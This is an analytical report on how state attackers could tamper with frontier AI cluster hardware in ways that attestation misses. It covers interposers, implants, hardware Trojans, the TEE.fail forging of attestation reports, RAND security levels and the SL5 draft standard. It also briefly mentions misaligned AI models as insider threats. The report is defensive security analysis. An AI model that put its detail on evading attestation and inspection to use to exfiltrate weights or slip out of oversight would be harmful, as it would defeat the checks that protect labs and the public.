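# State Attackers and the Hardware Tampering That Attestation Misses in Frontier AI Clusters

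## What attestation proves about a server and what tampering it misses

In attestation, a server or a single chip inside it proves its identity and sends a signed report of the firmware and settings it started with. Operators use it to decide which machines may receive secrets. In a data centre that trains or runs frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, the most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to compute its output from each input. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of these numbers, or parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Someone who copies the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model without its developer.

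A state might try to steal the weights or sabotage a training run by altering the hardware. Residual tampering is a physical change to hardware that leaves every attestation result as expected.

### The hardware in a frontier cluster

A cluster links many servers to work on one large job. Accelerators, often graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, do most of the arithmetic. Each has high-bandwidth memory inside its own package, and this memory holds model weights during computation. Host processors run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators. Their memory is usually on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. The PCIe bus connects host processors to accelerators, faster links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators to one another, and network cards connect the servers. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets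 staff restart, reconfigure and update the machine remotely. Power supplies, voltage regulators, cables, fans, pumps and coolant power, connect and cool the other hardware.

The newest designs, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, treat a whole rack as one unit. Each host processor in the NVL72 has 88 cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

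Weights can stay encrypted on disk but must be decrypted for computation. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is still too immature for AI at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. So a running cluster always holds unencrypted weights somewhere, and attestation gives the operator a rule for which machines may decrypt them.

### From the factory to the release of a secret

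The chain starts at manufacture, when the vendor burns a unique secret key into fuses in the silicon. The vendor also provides certificates that let outsiders confirm that a signature comes from a genuine chip. The small part of the chip that holds this key and measures the first code to run is called the root of trust. On Nvidia's H100, only one small security processor on the GPU can reach the key, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues pieced the design together from patents, talks, driver code and their own experiments.

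At start-up the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. Secure boot rejects any firmware without the vendor's signature. Measurement computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit changes, and stores it for the attestation report. The hashes are necessary because old firmware with known security flaws can still have a valid signature. The report also has to cover settings, because anyone who controls the host can change the GPU's security configuration, as Gu and colleagues point out.

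The chip then puts its identity, the hashes and the settings into a report, and signs it with a key derived from its built-in identity. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a reference manifest, a file of expected values. Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) describes this manifest and SPDM, a protocol that a device uses to identify itself to a server.

If everything matches, the machine receives a secret, which in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is the key that decrypts the model weights. A key server holds this key. The protected program on the machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The key server verifies the report, encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back, so only the program that made the request can decrypt it.

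That protected program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor and memory that the hardware prevents even the operating system from accessing. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's GPU protection extends a protected virtual machine on the host processor to the GPU, so it needs one of these on the host. A verifier must therefore check two reports, one from the host processor and one from the GPU, and confirm that both come from the same computer.

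An attestation report passes if its signature is valid, every hash in it matches the expected hash, and its settings satisfy the verifier's policy. Particular systems add details, but they check the same kinds of inputs. A server will therefore still pass after a physical change that leaves the signing key, the hashes and the settings unaltered.

### What a valid report does and does not imply

A valid attestation report is good evidence that a genuine chip from the vendor started with the listed firmware and settings. An attacker who replaces firmware, turns off memory isolation or substitutes a counterfeit accelerator without a vendor key should fail attestation. Product descriptions can suggest a broader guarantee. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers attestation as a way to verify the trustworthiness of "compute assets". Intel defines it more narrowly in release notes for its SGX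 software, as a demonstration that a piece of software is properly running on a platform.

Even the narrow conclusion depends on the signing key staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper from May 2026, reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Whoever has that secret can produce the chip's signature without the chip.

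An attestation report also does not establish where a machine is or who controls it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) treats this as the central gap in current practice, because attestation covers which code runs but not where it runs. An attacker can buy a genuine server, take it to a laboratory and obtain the same kind of genuine report that the server would produce in a guarded hall.

Measurements taken at start-up describe only the firmware as it was then, and repeating the attestation every hour repeats the same checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for attestation on every accelerator that handles protected weights. It lists tamper protection and physical inspection as separate requirements. That separation seems right, because the two sets of controls address different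 problems.

### Four kinds of residual tampering

Attestation misses four kinds of physical change: added parts with no identity, devices that read or alter data on a connection, changes inside a genuine chip, and changes to power, cooling or cabling.

An implant is a component or circuit that someone adds to equipment to spy on it or interfere with it. An extra chip on a motherboard, for example, holds no vendor key, and the root of trust never loads or hashes its code. The verifier collects reports from the devices on its list, so an unlisted chip that doesn't take part in the protocol has no effect on the result. Such a chip could still matter if it used the management controller, which Gu and colleagues count among the routes by which an attacker can query or change GPU settings. If the implant loaded different firmware or switched off a protection that way, the next report would show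 the change, but the report would look the same if the implant only listened to management traffic.

Nvidia is extending attestation to more devices. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, the company described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, host processors and switches in a rack as a single system. Attesting them together makes it harder to replace a listed device with a false one, but does nothing about a part that was never on the list.

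An interposer is a device placed between two parts, such as a processor and its memory, that reads or alters the data passing between them. The parts at both ends are genuine and start normally, and the attestation report contains hashes of their firmware but doesn't describe the wires between them. Encryption is the defence, but it protects some connections better than others. Nvidia's design assumes that an attacker can capture traffic on the PCIe bus, so it encrypts the data that crosses it. Thiergart and colleagues want the links between accelerators encrypted too. Some processors also check for suspicious memory layouts at start-up, but this can miss a device that changes its behaviour later. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* mentions a cheap interposer for the older DDR4 memory that got past such checks.

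A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's own circuits, made during design or manufacture. The chip still has its real key and loads the real firmware, so every hash is correct, because hashes cover code and not circuits. Worse, the altered chip produces the report on itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms. The problem is harder when a processor consists of several smaller dies, or chiplets, from different suppliers. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that a central root-of-trust chiplet can monitor only part of what the other chiplets do, so a malicious chiplet can evade it, and that an untrusted manufacturer can also compromise the root of trust.

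Someone could also alter a genuine chip after it leaves the factory by opening the package and probing the connection between the GPU's cores and its memory. Nvidia's threat model excludes this as highly impractical. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 therefore does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory and relies on access controls alone. If an attacker did this and left the chip working, the fused key and the firmware would be unchanged.

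Attestation also misses tampering with power, cooling and cabling. A processor's power draw varies with the data it handles, so a sensor on the supply can pick up information, and a disturbance in voltage can cause errors. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* lists both among the known physical attacks. Altered cooling can slow chips down or push them outside the range in which they work reliably. The firmware hash is the same whether or not the power supply has been tampered with. Temperature and voltage sensors may well detect a change, but monitoring them requires its own staff and thresholds, and a valid attestation report does not replace it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses these risks through the building, with dedicated power conditioning against power-line analysis and hardened, alarmed conduit for cables that leave the secure area.

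Better cryptography could do more to defeat tampering with a connection than to defeat the other kinds. Researchers have also shown the shortcomings of current cryptography most clearly for this kind of tampering.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, describes an attack on DDR5, the memory type in recent Intel and AMD servers. The team placed an interposer between a memory module and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. The set-up used second-hand equipment and cost under $1,000; earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. Two similar attacks from the same period, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

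The weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext is a function $C=E_K(a,P)$ of the key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $P$, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out a secret key while the processor was signing with it. Intel's earlier SGX for client machines resisted this because its encryption varied with every write. Intel gave that up in the server version to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

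Chuang and colleagues report results against three vendors' protections:

| Protection | What the researchers obtained | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX, on 5th-generation Xeon | The key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, from a machine with the status "UpToDate" | They could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked |
| AMD SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding, on Zen 5 | Signing keys from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine | Secrets leaked from a machine that should have hidden them |
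| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Acceptance of a GPU report that came from a different computer | Work passed attestation while running with no TEE protection |

The Intel and AMD rows show different failures. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX hold their attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it, and an attacker with that key can forge reports. The AMD result exposed what was running inside the protected machine, which harms anyone whose secrets are there.

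The researchers got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from any GPU. The GPU's trust anchor is a protected virtual machine on the host processor, and with Intel's key the researchers could forge evidence of such a machine where none existed. They then presented a valid report from a GPU elsewhere as their own. This let them run two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any protection while verification still passed.

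TEE.fail thus combines two separate problems. The interposer is residual tampering in the strict sense, since the machine's status stayed "UpToDate" with the device attached. The stolen key is a further problem that extends beyond the altered machine, because whoever holds it can sign reports about work running anywhere. If a key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel platform, an attacker who can reach it and has a copy of the encrypted weights could then have the weight key sent to a computer in their own laboratory.

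The demonstration is a limited model of a covert operation. The researchers owned the machines, could take their time, and connected their interposer to a logic analyser, a piece of laboratory equipment. They also modified the operating system kernel, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists a compromised kernel among the attack's requirements. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that a state could keep a similar device working in a guarded hall for months. But it does show that even hobbyists could afford the attack, which leaves restricted access to the hardware as these systems' main protection.

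### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025, the day the research was published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the platforms the research extends to, and states that it "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are likewise out of scope for SEV-SNP. The AMD notice's revision history has no later entry.

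Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code that it can update on deployed chips. Intel did release a microcode update in August 2026 for a flaw within scope, an access-control weakness in TDX on Xeon 6 (Intel, 2026).

The exclusion of physical attacks predates TEE.fail and was never total. In an earlier white paper, Intel said TDX offered some protection against limited physical attacks on memory, including capture and modification of its contents, but none against replay of old contents. Google's security review, *Intel TDX 1.5 full report*, describes a threat model concerned mainly with malicious or compromised software on the host. Nvidia's threat model covers interception of PCIe traffic outside the GPU package but not probing of the memory inside it.

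The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants access by a platform's owner or intruder to be "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may be the right standard for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator. But viability depends on the attacker's budget and the target's value, and both are higher when a state is after frontier weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights calls for trusted execution environments (TEEs) with protection against physical attacks at the two highest of its five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues set similar requirements and find that commercial accelerators don't meet them. They note that even on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host processor. TEE.fail defeated that component on Intel and AMD machines.

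### Changes in 2026

In 2026, Intel made the clearest change of any vendor by introducing Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines these as signed statements that a specific Intel platform belongs to a named owner. A verifier can use them to reject a genuine machine that belongs to somebody else. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum, has announced a first tool for extracting the platform identities that these statements require. AMD already had a way to tie an attestation report to a particular cloud provider.

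Others have built on the same idea. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that adds a second root of trust, from the data centre operator, to the chip maker's. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its Intel, AMD or Arm processors, and each check takes a few milliseconds. Because the vendor's certificates bind an attestation key to the processor it came from, a key stolen from a processor the organisation has not certified would not help an attacker. Certifying processors this way is worthwhile for a lab that runs its own cluster, because it adds little overhead and forces the attacker to tamper with one of the lab's own machines.

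Hardware has changed less. Intel's *SoC Memory Protection* (2026) covers both memory encryption, with an integrity option, and checks for aliased memory, where two addresses lead to the same location. Integrity protection can detect an interposer that alters data, but not one that only reads it, as in TEE.fail. Nvidia presents Vera Rubin as its first rack-scale TEE. Its host processors use a different type of memory, LPDDR5X, so the TEE.fail result does not automatically apply to them, but that alone is not evidence that they would resist such an attack. Sakurai wrote in September that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic.

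Ownership checks also miss the case that matters most to a frontier lab, where someone alters a server before delivery and the lab then registers it as its own. That server has the right owner, processor identifier and firmware. Sakurai excludes supply-chain compromise and physical access to an organisation's own machines from the threat model, and leaves them to the organisation's procurement and physical security.

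## Setting the attacker with security levels for AI labs

How much procurement checking and physical security a lab needs depends on which attackers it expects. A locked hall and a reputable supplier may be enough against a criminal gang but do little against an intelligence service that has spent a year preparing. An assessor should therefore specify the attacker before judging whether a lock or an inspection is good enough. An assessor who starts with the measures can too easily pick ones the lab can afford and then imagine an attacker they would stop.

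This report takes its terms for attackers and security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for each class. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number.

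### The five attacker classes

| Class | People | Time and budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access to sensitive systems |
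| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state attacker can also use an insider. RAND classifies operations rather than countries, and the same state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. It estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. A lab choosing between OC4 and OC5 is therefore mostly judging how badly a state wants its models.

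The budgets are a poor guide to who can tamper with hardware. An OC1 operation could afford the equipment for TEE.fail, although the researchers were far more skilled than an OC1 attacker. Reaching the machine or its supplier unnoticed is harder than buying the equipment, and a state has people trained for that. RAND also warns against judging feasibility by the full cost of an attack. States reuse the capabilities they build, so later operations cost them much less than the first, and an assessor who prices an implant as a one-off project will overestimate what it costs a state.

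An attacker's class also doesn't specify the attacker's goal. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft of weights, not sabotage, so an assessor worried about a corrupted training run can use its attacker classes but not its feasibility estimates. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. Some of these insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so hardware inspection can cover only part of that risk. The new scheme keeps the five attacker classes but has 44 attack vectors and its own set of five levels. RAND presents these levels as what a lab would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker.

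Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting covertly. RAND expects labs to find it much harder to defend themselves in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. For hardware, the assessor should also record whether the attacker can reach equipment before delivery, because ownership checks won't help if it can.

### The feasibility scores

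RAND (2024) based its estimates on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and met in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average.

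A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each additional point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80%. These are the scores for physical access and supply chains. OC1 and OC2 get a 1 or a 2 on every row.

| Attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
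| Physical access to devices in other locations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain: services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: code and infrastructure in the codebase | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |

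Penetration of physical hardware security means defeating the protections built into a device that the attacker has already reached. RAND's experts thought this hard even for states, and gave OC4 a 20–40% chance of success and OC5 a 40–60% chance. It is one of nine attacks in the full table (RAND's text counts eight) that score 1 for every non-state class and higher for at least one state class. Four of the nine are physical. A lab that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them.

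RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, so these scores are not an attacker's odds against a frontier lab. The 60–80% chance of direct physical access for OC5 describes a target much less secure than a guarded AI data centre. The score for hardware penetration applies better to a frontier lab. Because that attack consists of defeating a particular defence, RAND told the experts to assume that the target had it.

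The scores for equipment suppliers require even more care to interpret because that row covers printers, operating systems, chat software and video calls as well as computers, GPUs and the wiring in the walls. RAND's examples include well-known compromises of software suppliers. A score of 5 therefore supports the claim that a state can probably compromise a typical company through one of its suppliers, but it is weak evidence that a state can alter an accelerator and have it pass every test on arrival.

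RAND also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if several more steps remain. An implant that gave access to a management network could count without sending out any weights. The scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and risks, so a low score for military takeover doesn't mean that an army would struggle to enter a data centre.

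Repeated attempts push the other way. If each of $n$ independent operations succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If OC4 has a 20–40% chance of penetrating hardware security in one attempt, three independent attempts would give it a 49–78% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent, and a protection that defeats the first may well defeat the next for the same reason. Still, RAND's single-operation scores understate the danger from a state that can try repeatedly.

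### How far the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5. They also disagreed more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking. So the scores that matter most for hardware tampering by a state are among the least settled in the table.

They were just as divided about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

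Secrecy accounts for some of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting known cases would systematically underestimate what states can do, and it suggests that its own scores may also be too low. The warning is fair, but outsiders can't check the testimony behind it, and assessors can't use it to work out how much higher the true scores might be.

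A lab can judge each measure against OC4 and then against OC5, and see whether the decision changes. If a measure is worth its cost in both cases, the lab can adopt it without settling which attacker it faces. If the measure is worth its cost only against OC5, the lab has to decide whether it is itself among a state's few top priorities.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which processes data inside trusted execution environments, should be a strategic next step. RAND's recommendation requires those environments to resist physical attack. Existing GPU versions did not, so a lab that only turns on the commercial product hasn't met the recommendation.

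### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require of hardware

RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for the attack it protects against. By that rule, defences against attacks that penetrate hardware security first become necessary at SL4. OC2 scores 2 for attacks through equipment suppliers, so some supplier checks start at SL2, where RAND asks for a review of vendors' security.

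At SL3, the main hardware requirement is to choose suppliers for their security. The lab buys servers, staff devices and peripherals only from providers that a review has found relatively secure, and avoids companies facing allegations of espionage. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material needs security comparable to the lab's own. Staff also sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, for example every month. RAND wants the lab to monitor and secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

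At SL4, the lab no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at security-critical points. It audits the source code of all hardware it uses on its devices and validates the hardware as secure. RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" here, which is a problem because a frontier cluster consists largely of GPUs and the network between them. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use, and all traffic between the protected machines and the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.

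SL5 adds routine, rigorous inspection of every device in the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs, unauthorised devices and replaced cables. The lab formally verifies the hardware components that the security of the weights depends on, proving mathematically that they behave as specified. It either develops hardware itself or buys from suppliers that highly reliable sources, such as the national security community, continuously vet and recommend. For production use, RAND also proposes new tamper-resistant devices that hold the weights and never release them. RAND wants their enclosure to meet level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, but the standard stops at level 4, so nobody can meet the requirement as written.

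The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND defines an independent layer as one that should still hold if all the others fail. An attestation service and a key server that relies on its results would count as one layer, because an altered machine that passes attestation can also get keys from the server.

These requirements cover residual tampering unevenly. Careful sourcing reduces the risk of a dishonest supplier but does nothing about interception in transit. A source-code audit can find a backdoor in firmware but not an extra chip on the board. Weekly inspection is likely to find a crude interposer or a swapped cable but very unlikely to find a change inside a sealed chip. Formal verification shows that a design is correct, so it misses a hardware Trojan added at the factory, which makes the chip differ from its design. Even SL5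 depends mainly on the choice of supplier to protect against hardware Trojans.

RAND also makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. It offers the measures at every level as a rough benchmark, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

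### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that labs can build to. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre providers. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware procurement and organisational skills.

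The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND's OC5, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. But it protects more than RAND did, because its critical assets include research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as weights. It also aims to preserve the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their secrecy, which brings sabotage into scope. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, and they argue that states would have strong incentives to acquire its models or to keep rivals from having them. They also count misaligned AI models as an insider threat, although this version contains no measures specific to them.

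The draft models its buildings on US intelligence standards for rooms that hold highly classified information. Which parts of those standards apply depends on whether the lab is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, so a lab that decides this late could find that it has built the wrong facility.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reprints each selected control and adds guidance or specific values for SL5. This suits organisations that already use the catalogue and makes the additions easy to see. Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete, so a lab that met all its requirements would not yet have reached SL5. SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and the Task Force plans to map its requirements to them in later versions.

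The draft adds least on the hardware supply chain. For component testing, supplier diversity, custom-built critical parts and developer screening, its advice is mostly to apply SP 800-161, NIST's existing guidance on supply-chain risk. One specific addition is testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance to confirm that memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks work. This would expose an accelerator with faulty protections, but one with a well-made hardware Trojan could pass because its security features would still work.

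By contrast, Thiergart and colleagues detail the features an accelerator should have and urge labs to approach chip makers before designs go to manufacture, which fits a draft about long lead times. But the appendix of open questions lists only two under supply-chain security, and both are about screening data for hostile content. The draft leaves a lot to general guidance for an attacker who scores 5 on supply-chain attacks in RAND's table, and assessors will have to work out largely on their own what inspecting delivered hardware should involve.

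### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST's work on the subject is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies the threats that differ. NIST released the draft as SP 800-239 in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, and NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines.

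In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious actors, including nation-states, target servers, accelerators and networking equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They say intense demand for AI hardware has created a supply chain that is "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured".

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, although most defences against residual tampering lie in those areas. The draft also has no attacker classes, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation should hold against a criminal group or an OC5 operation.

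Its account of hardware security is also optimistic. Guo and Tomlinson describe roots of trust as effective against hardware and firmware attacks, but their example is an attack on the firmware that starts a server, which a root of trust can measure. They also write that confidential computing keeps data isolated from the data centre's operators, without mentioning that the main vendors exclude physical attacks. An assessor can cite the draft as evidence that NIST takes the threat seriously, but not as evidence that attestation covers that threat.

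### Reading the labs' own policies

RAND designed its levels to fit the voluntary policies in which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND wrote in 2024 that such policies often defined a level by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

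Such commitments can be weaker than they sound. "State actors" might mean OC4 or OC5, and an OC5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 attacker. A promise to prevent the theft of weights does not cover sabotage. A policy can also name a state attacker without requiring anyone to open and inspect a server. A lab would take on hardware requirements if it adopted RAND's SL4 or SL5 benchmark in full, but not if it only named the same attacker as RAND.

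Taking part in the SL5 work also doesn't commit a lab to anything. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but add that being listed doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the whole document. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 and lets them decide whether to use it.

These policies are voluntary and companies can revise them, so an assessor should work from the version in force. The assessor should check which class of attacker the policy addresses, whether it protects training runs as well as weights, and how it addresses insiders and suppliers whom a state has recruited. If the policy does not mention physical changes to hardware, the assessor should treat them as uncovered until the lab produces inspection records and supplier contracts that cover them.

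## Judging whether tampering can steal model weights

An implant in a server that passes attestation gives a spy access to that server, but not necessarily a copy of the weights. Stealing the weights requires five conditions. The altered part must reach a machine that handles the target model, and readable data must pass it. The part must select or store the relevant data. That data must leave the site, and the theft must go unnoticed until enough of it has left.

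Let $p_1$ be the chance that the part reaches the right machine, and let each later $p_i$ be the chance that the next condition holds once the earlier ones do. The chance of theft is then

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5.$$

$P$ is about 3% if every factor is 50%, and about 33% if every factor is 80%. Cutting any one factor to a tenth of its value also cuts $P$ to a tenth, so a defender can greatly reduce $P$ with one very strong control.

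An assessor who estimates each factor in the formula for an average attacker will get too low a result, because an operation skilled enough to alter a chip at the factory is probably also good at hiding its traffic. The attacker also chooses where to put the implant, so the assessor should estimate the chain separately for each plausible position and judge the lab by the worst one.

### Reaching a machine that handles the model

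Frontier developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Someone who alters a server at a supplier may not know which customer will get it, let alone which job it will run.

Suppose that 2% of a site's servers ever handle the target model and that altered servers end up in random positions. One altered server then has a 2% chance of being useful. The chance that at least one is useful rises to 18% with ten altered servers and 87% with a hundred. Tampering in bulk makes a useful placement likely, but it also gives inspectors a hundred chances to find an implant. Intercepting a known delivery requires fewer altered parts but better intelligence.

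A defender can make placement harder by limiting how many machines would be useful to an attacker. The SL5 draft standard does this with weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network where machines may handle protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues admit only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those used for training, inference and research on a model's internals. Experiments that AI models run on their own take place outside the enclaves. After delivery, a lab could also pick enclave servers at random from a larger order, because a separate order for the enclave would show the supplier which units to alter.

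### Finding readable data

Tampering can help an attacker steal weights if it is on the route from storage through the network card and host processor to the accelerators, on the links between accelerators, or inside the accelerators. Many other parts of a server, such as fans and power supplies, never carry weights.

Reading from such a position can be enough to copy a whole model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes research published in 2021 in which attackers with physical access to a GPU extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Those networks were tiny by frontier standards, so the research is evidence that weights can be read from an unencrypted link, but not that anyone could record trillions of them.

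Encrypting the links and the host's memory removes most of the places outside the accelerator package where an attacker could read the weights. It doesn't protect the accelerator's cores, which work on decrypted data. An interposer like the one in TEE.fail can also sometimes extract keys even from encrypted host memory.

### How splitting a model limits what one part sees

The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers split them. They may put different layers on different accelerators, divide the matrices within each layer, or do both. Assume a model of 2 terabytes (TB), split evenly over 64 accelerators. Each holds

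$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{64} \approx 31\ \text{GB},$$

or 1.6% of the model. An implant that can read only one accelerator's memory gets a slice that won't run. The slice may still be informative, because the sizes and arrangement of the matrices reveal something about the architecture, but the attacker does not have the model.

Operators usually run many copies of a finished model, which weakens this protection. An attacker needs one altered accelerator in each of the 64 positions, but they can be in different copies. If altered accelerators end up in random positions, the expected number needed to cover all 64 is

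$$64\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{64}\right)\approx 304.$$

By the same arithmetic, if each restart gave a single altered accelerator a random position, it would receive every slice after about 304 restarts on average. Fixing each accelerator's position prevents that but reduces flexibility.

The 31 GB figure also counts only what an accelerator stores. In some training set-ups, each accelerator stores only its own slice of the model but fetches the other slices layer by layer as needed, so the whole model passes through every accelerator at every training step. Link encryption would stop an interposer from reading those transfers, but a hardware Trojan inside the accelerator would have access to the decrypted data. An assessor therefore has to ask the lab's engineers how they split the model and what each position receives, because dividing the model's size by the number of accelerators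 can greatly underestimate how much of the model is exposed.

### Training clusters and inference racks

The weights change at every training step, so slices copied on different days belong to slightly different models. The mismatch shrinks towards the end of a run, when the changes are small. Training software also regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's state. The storage servers and the links to them therefore handle the whole model repeatedly, and they deserve more attention as targets for theft than any single accelerator.

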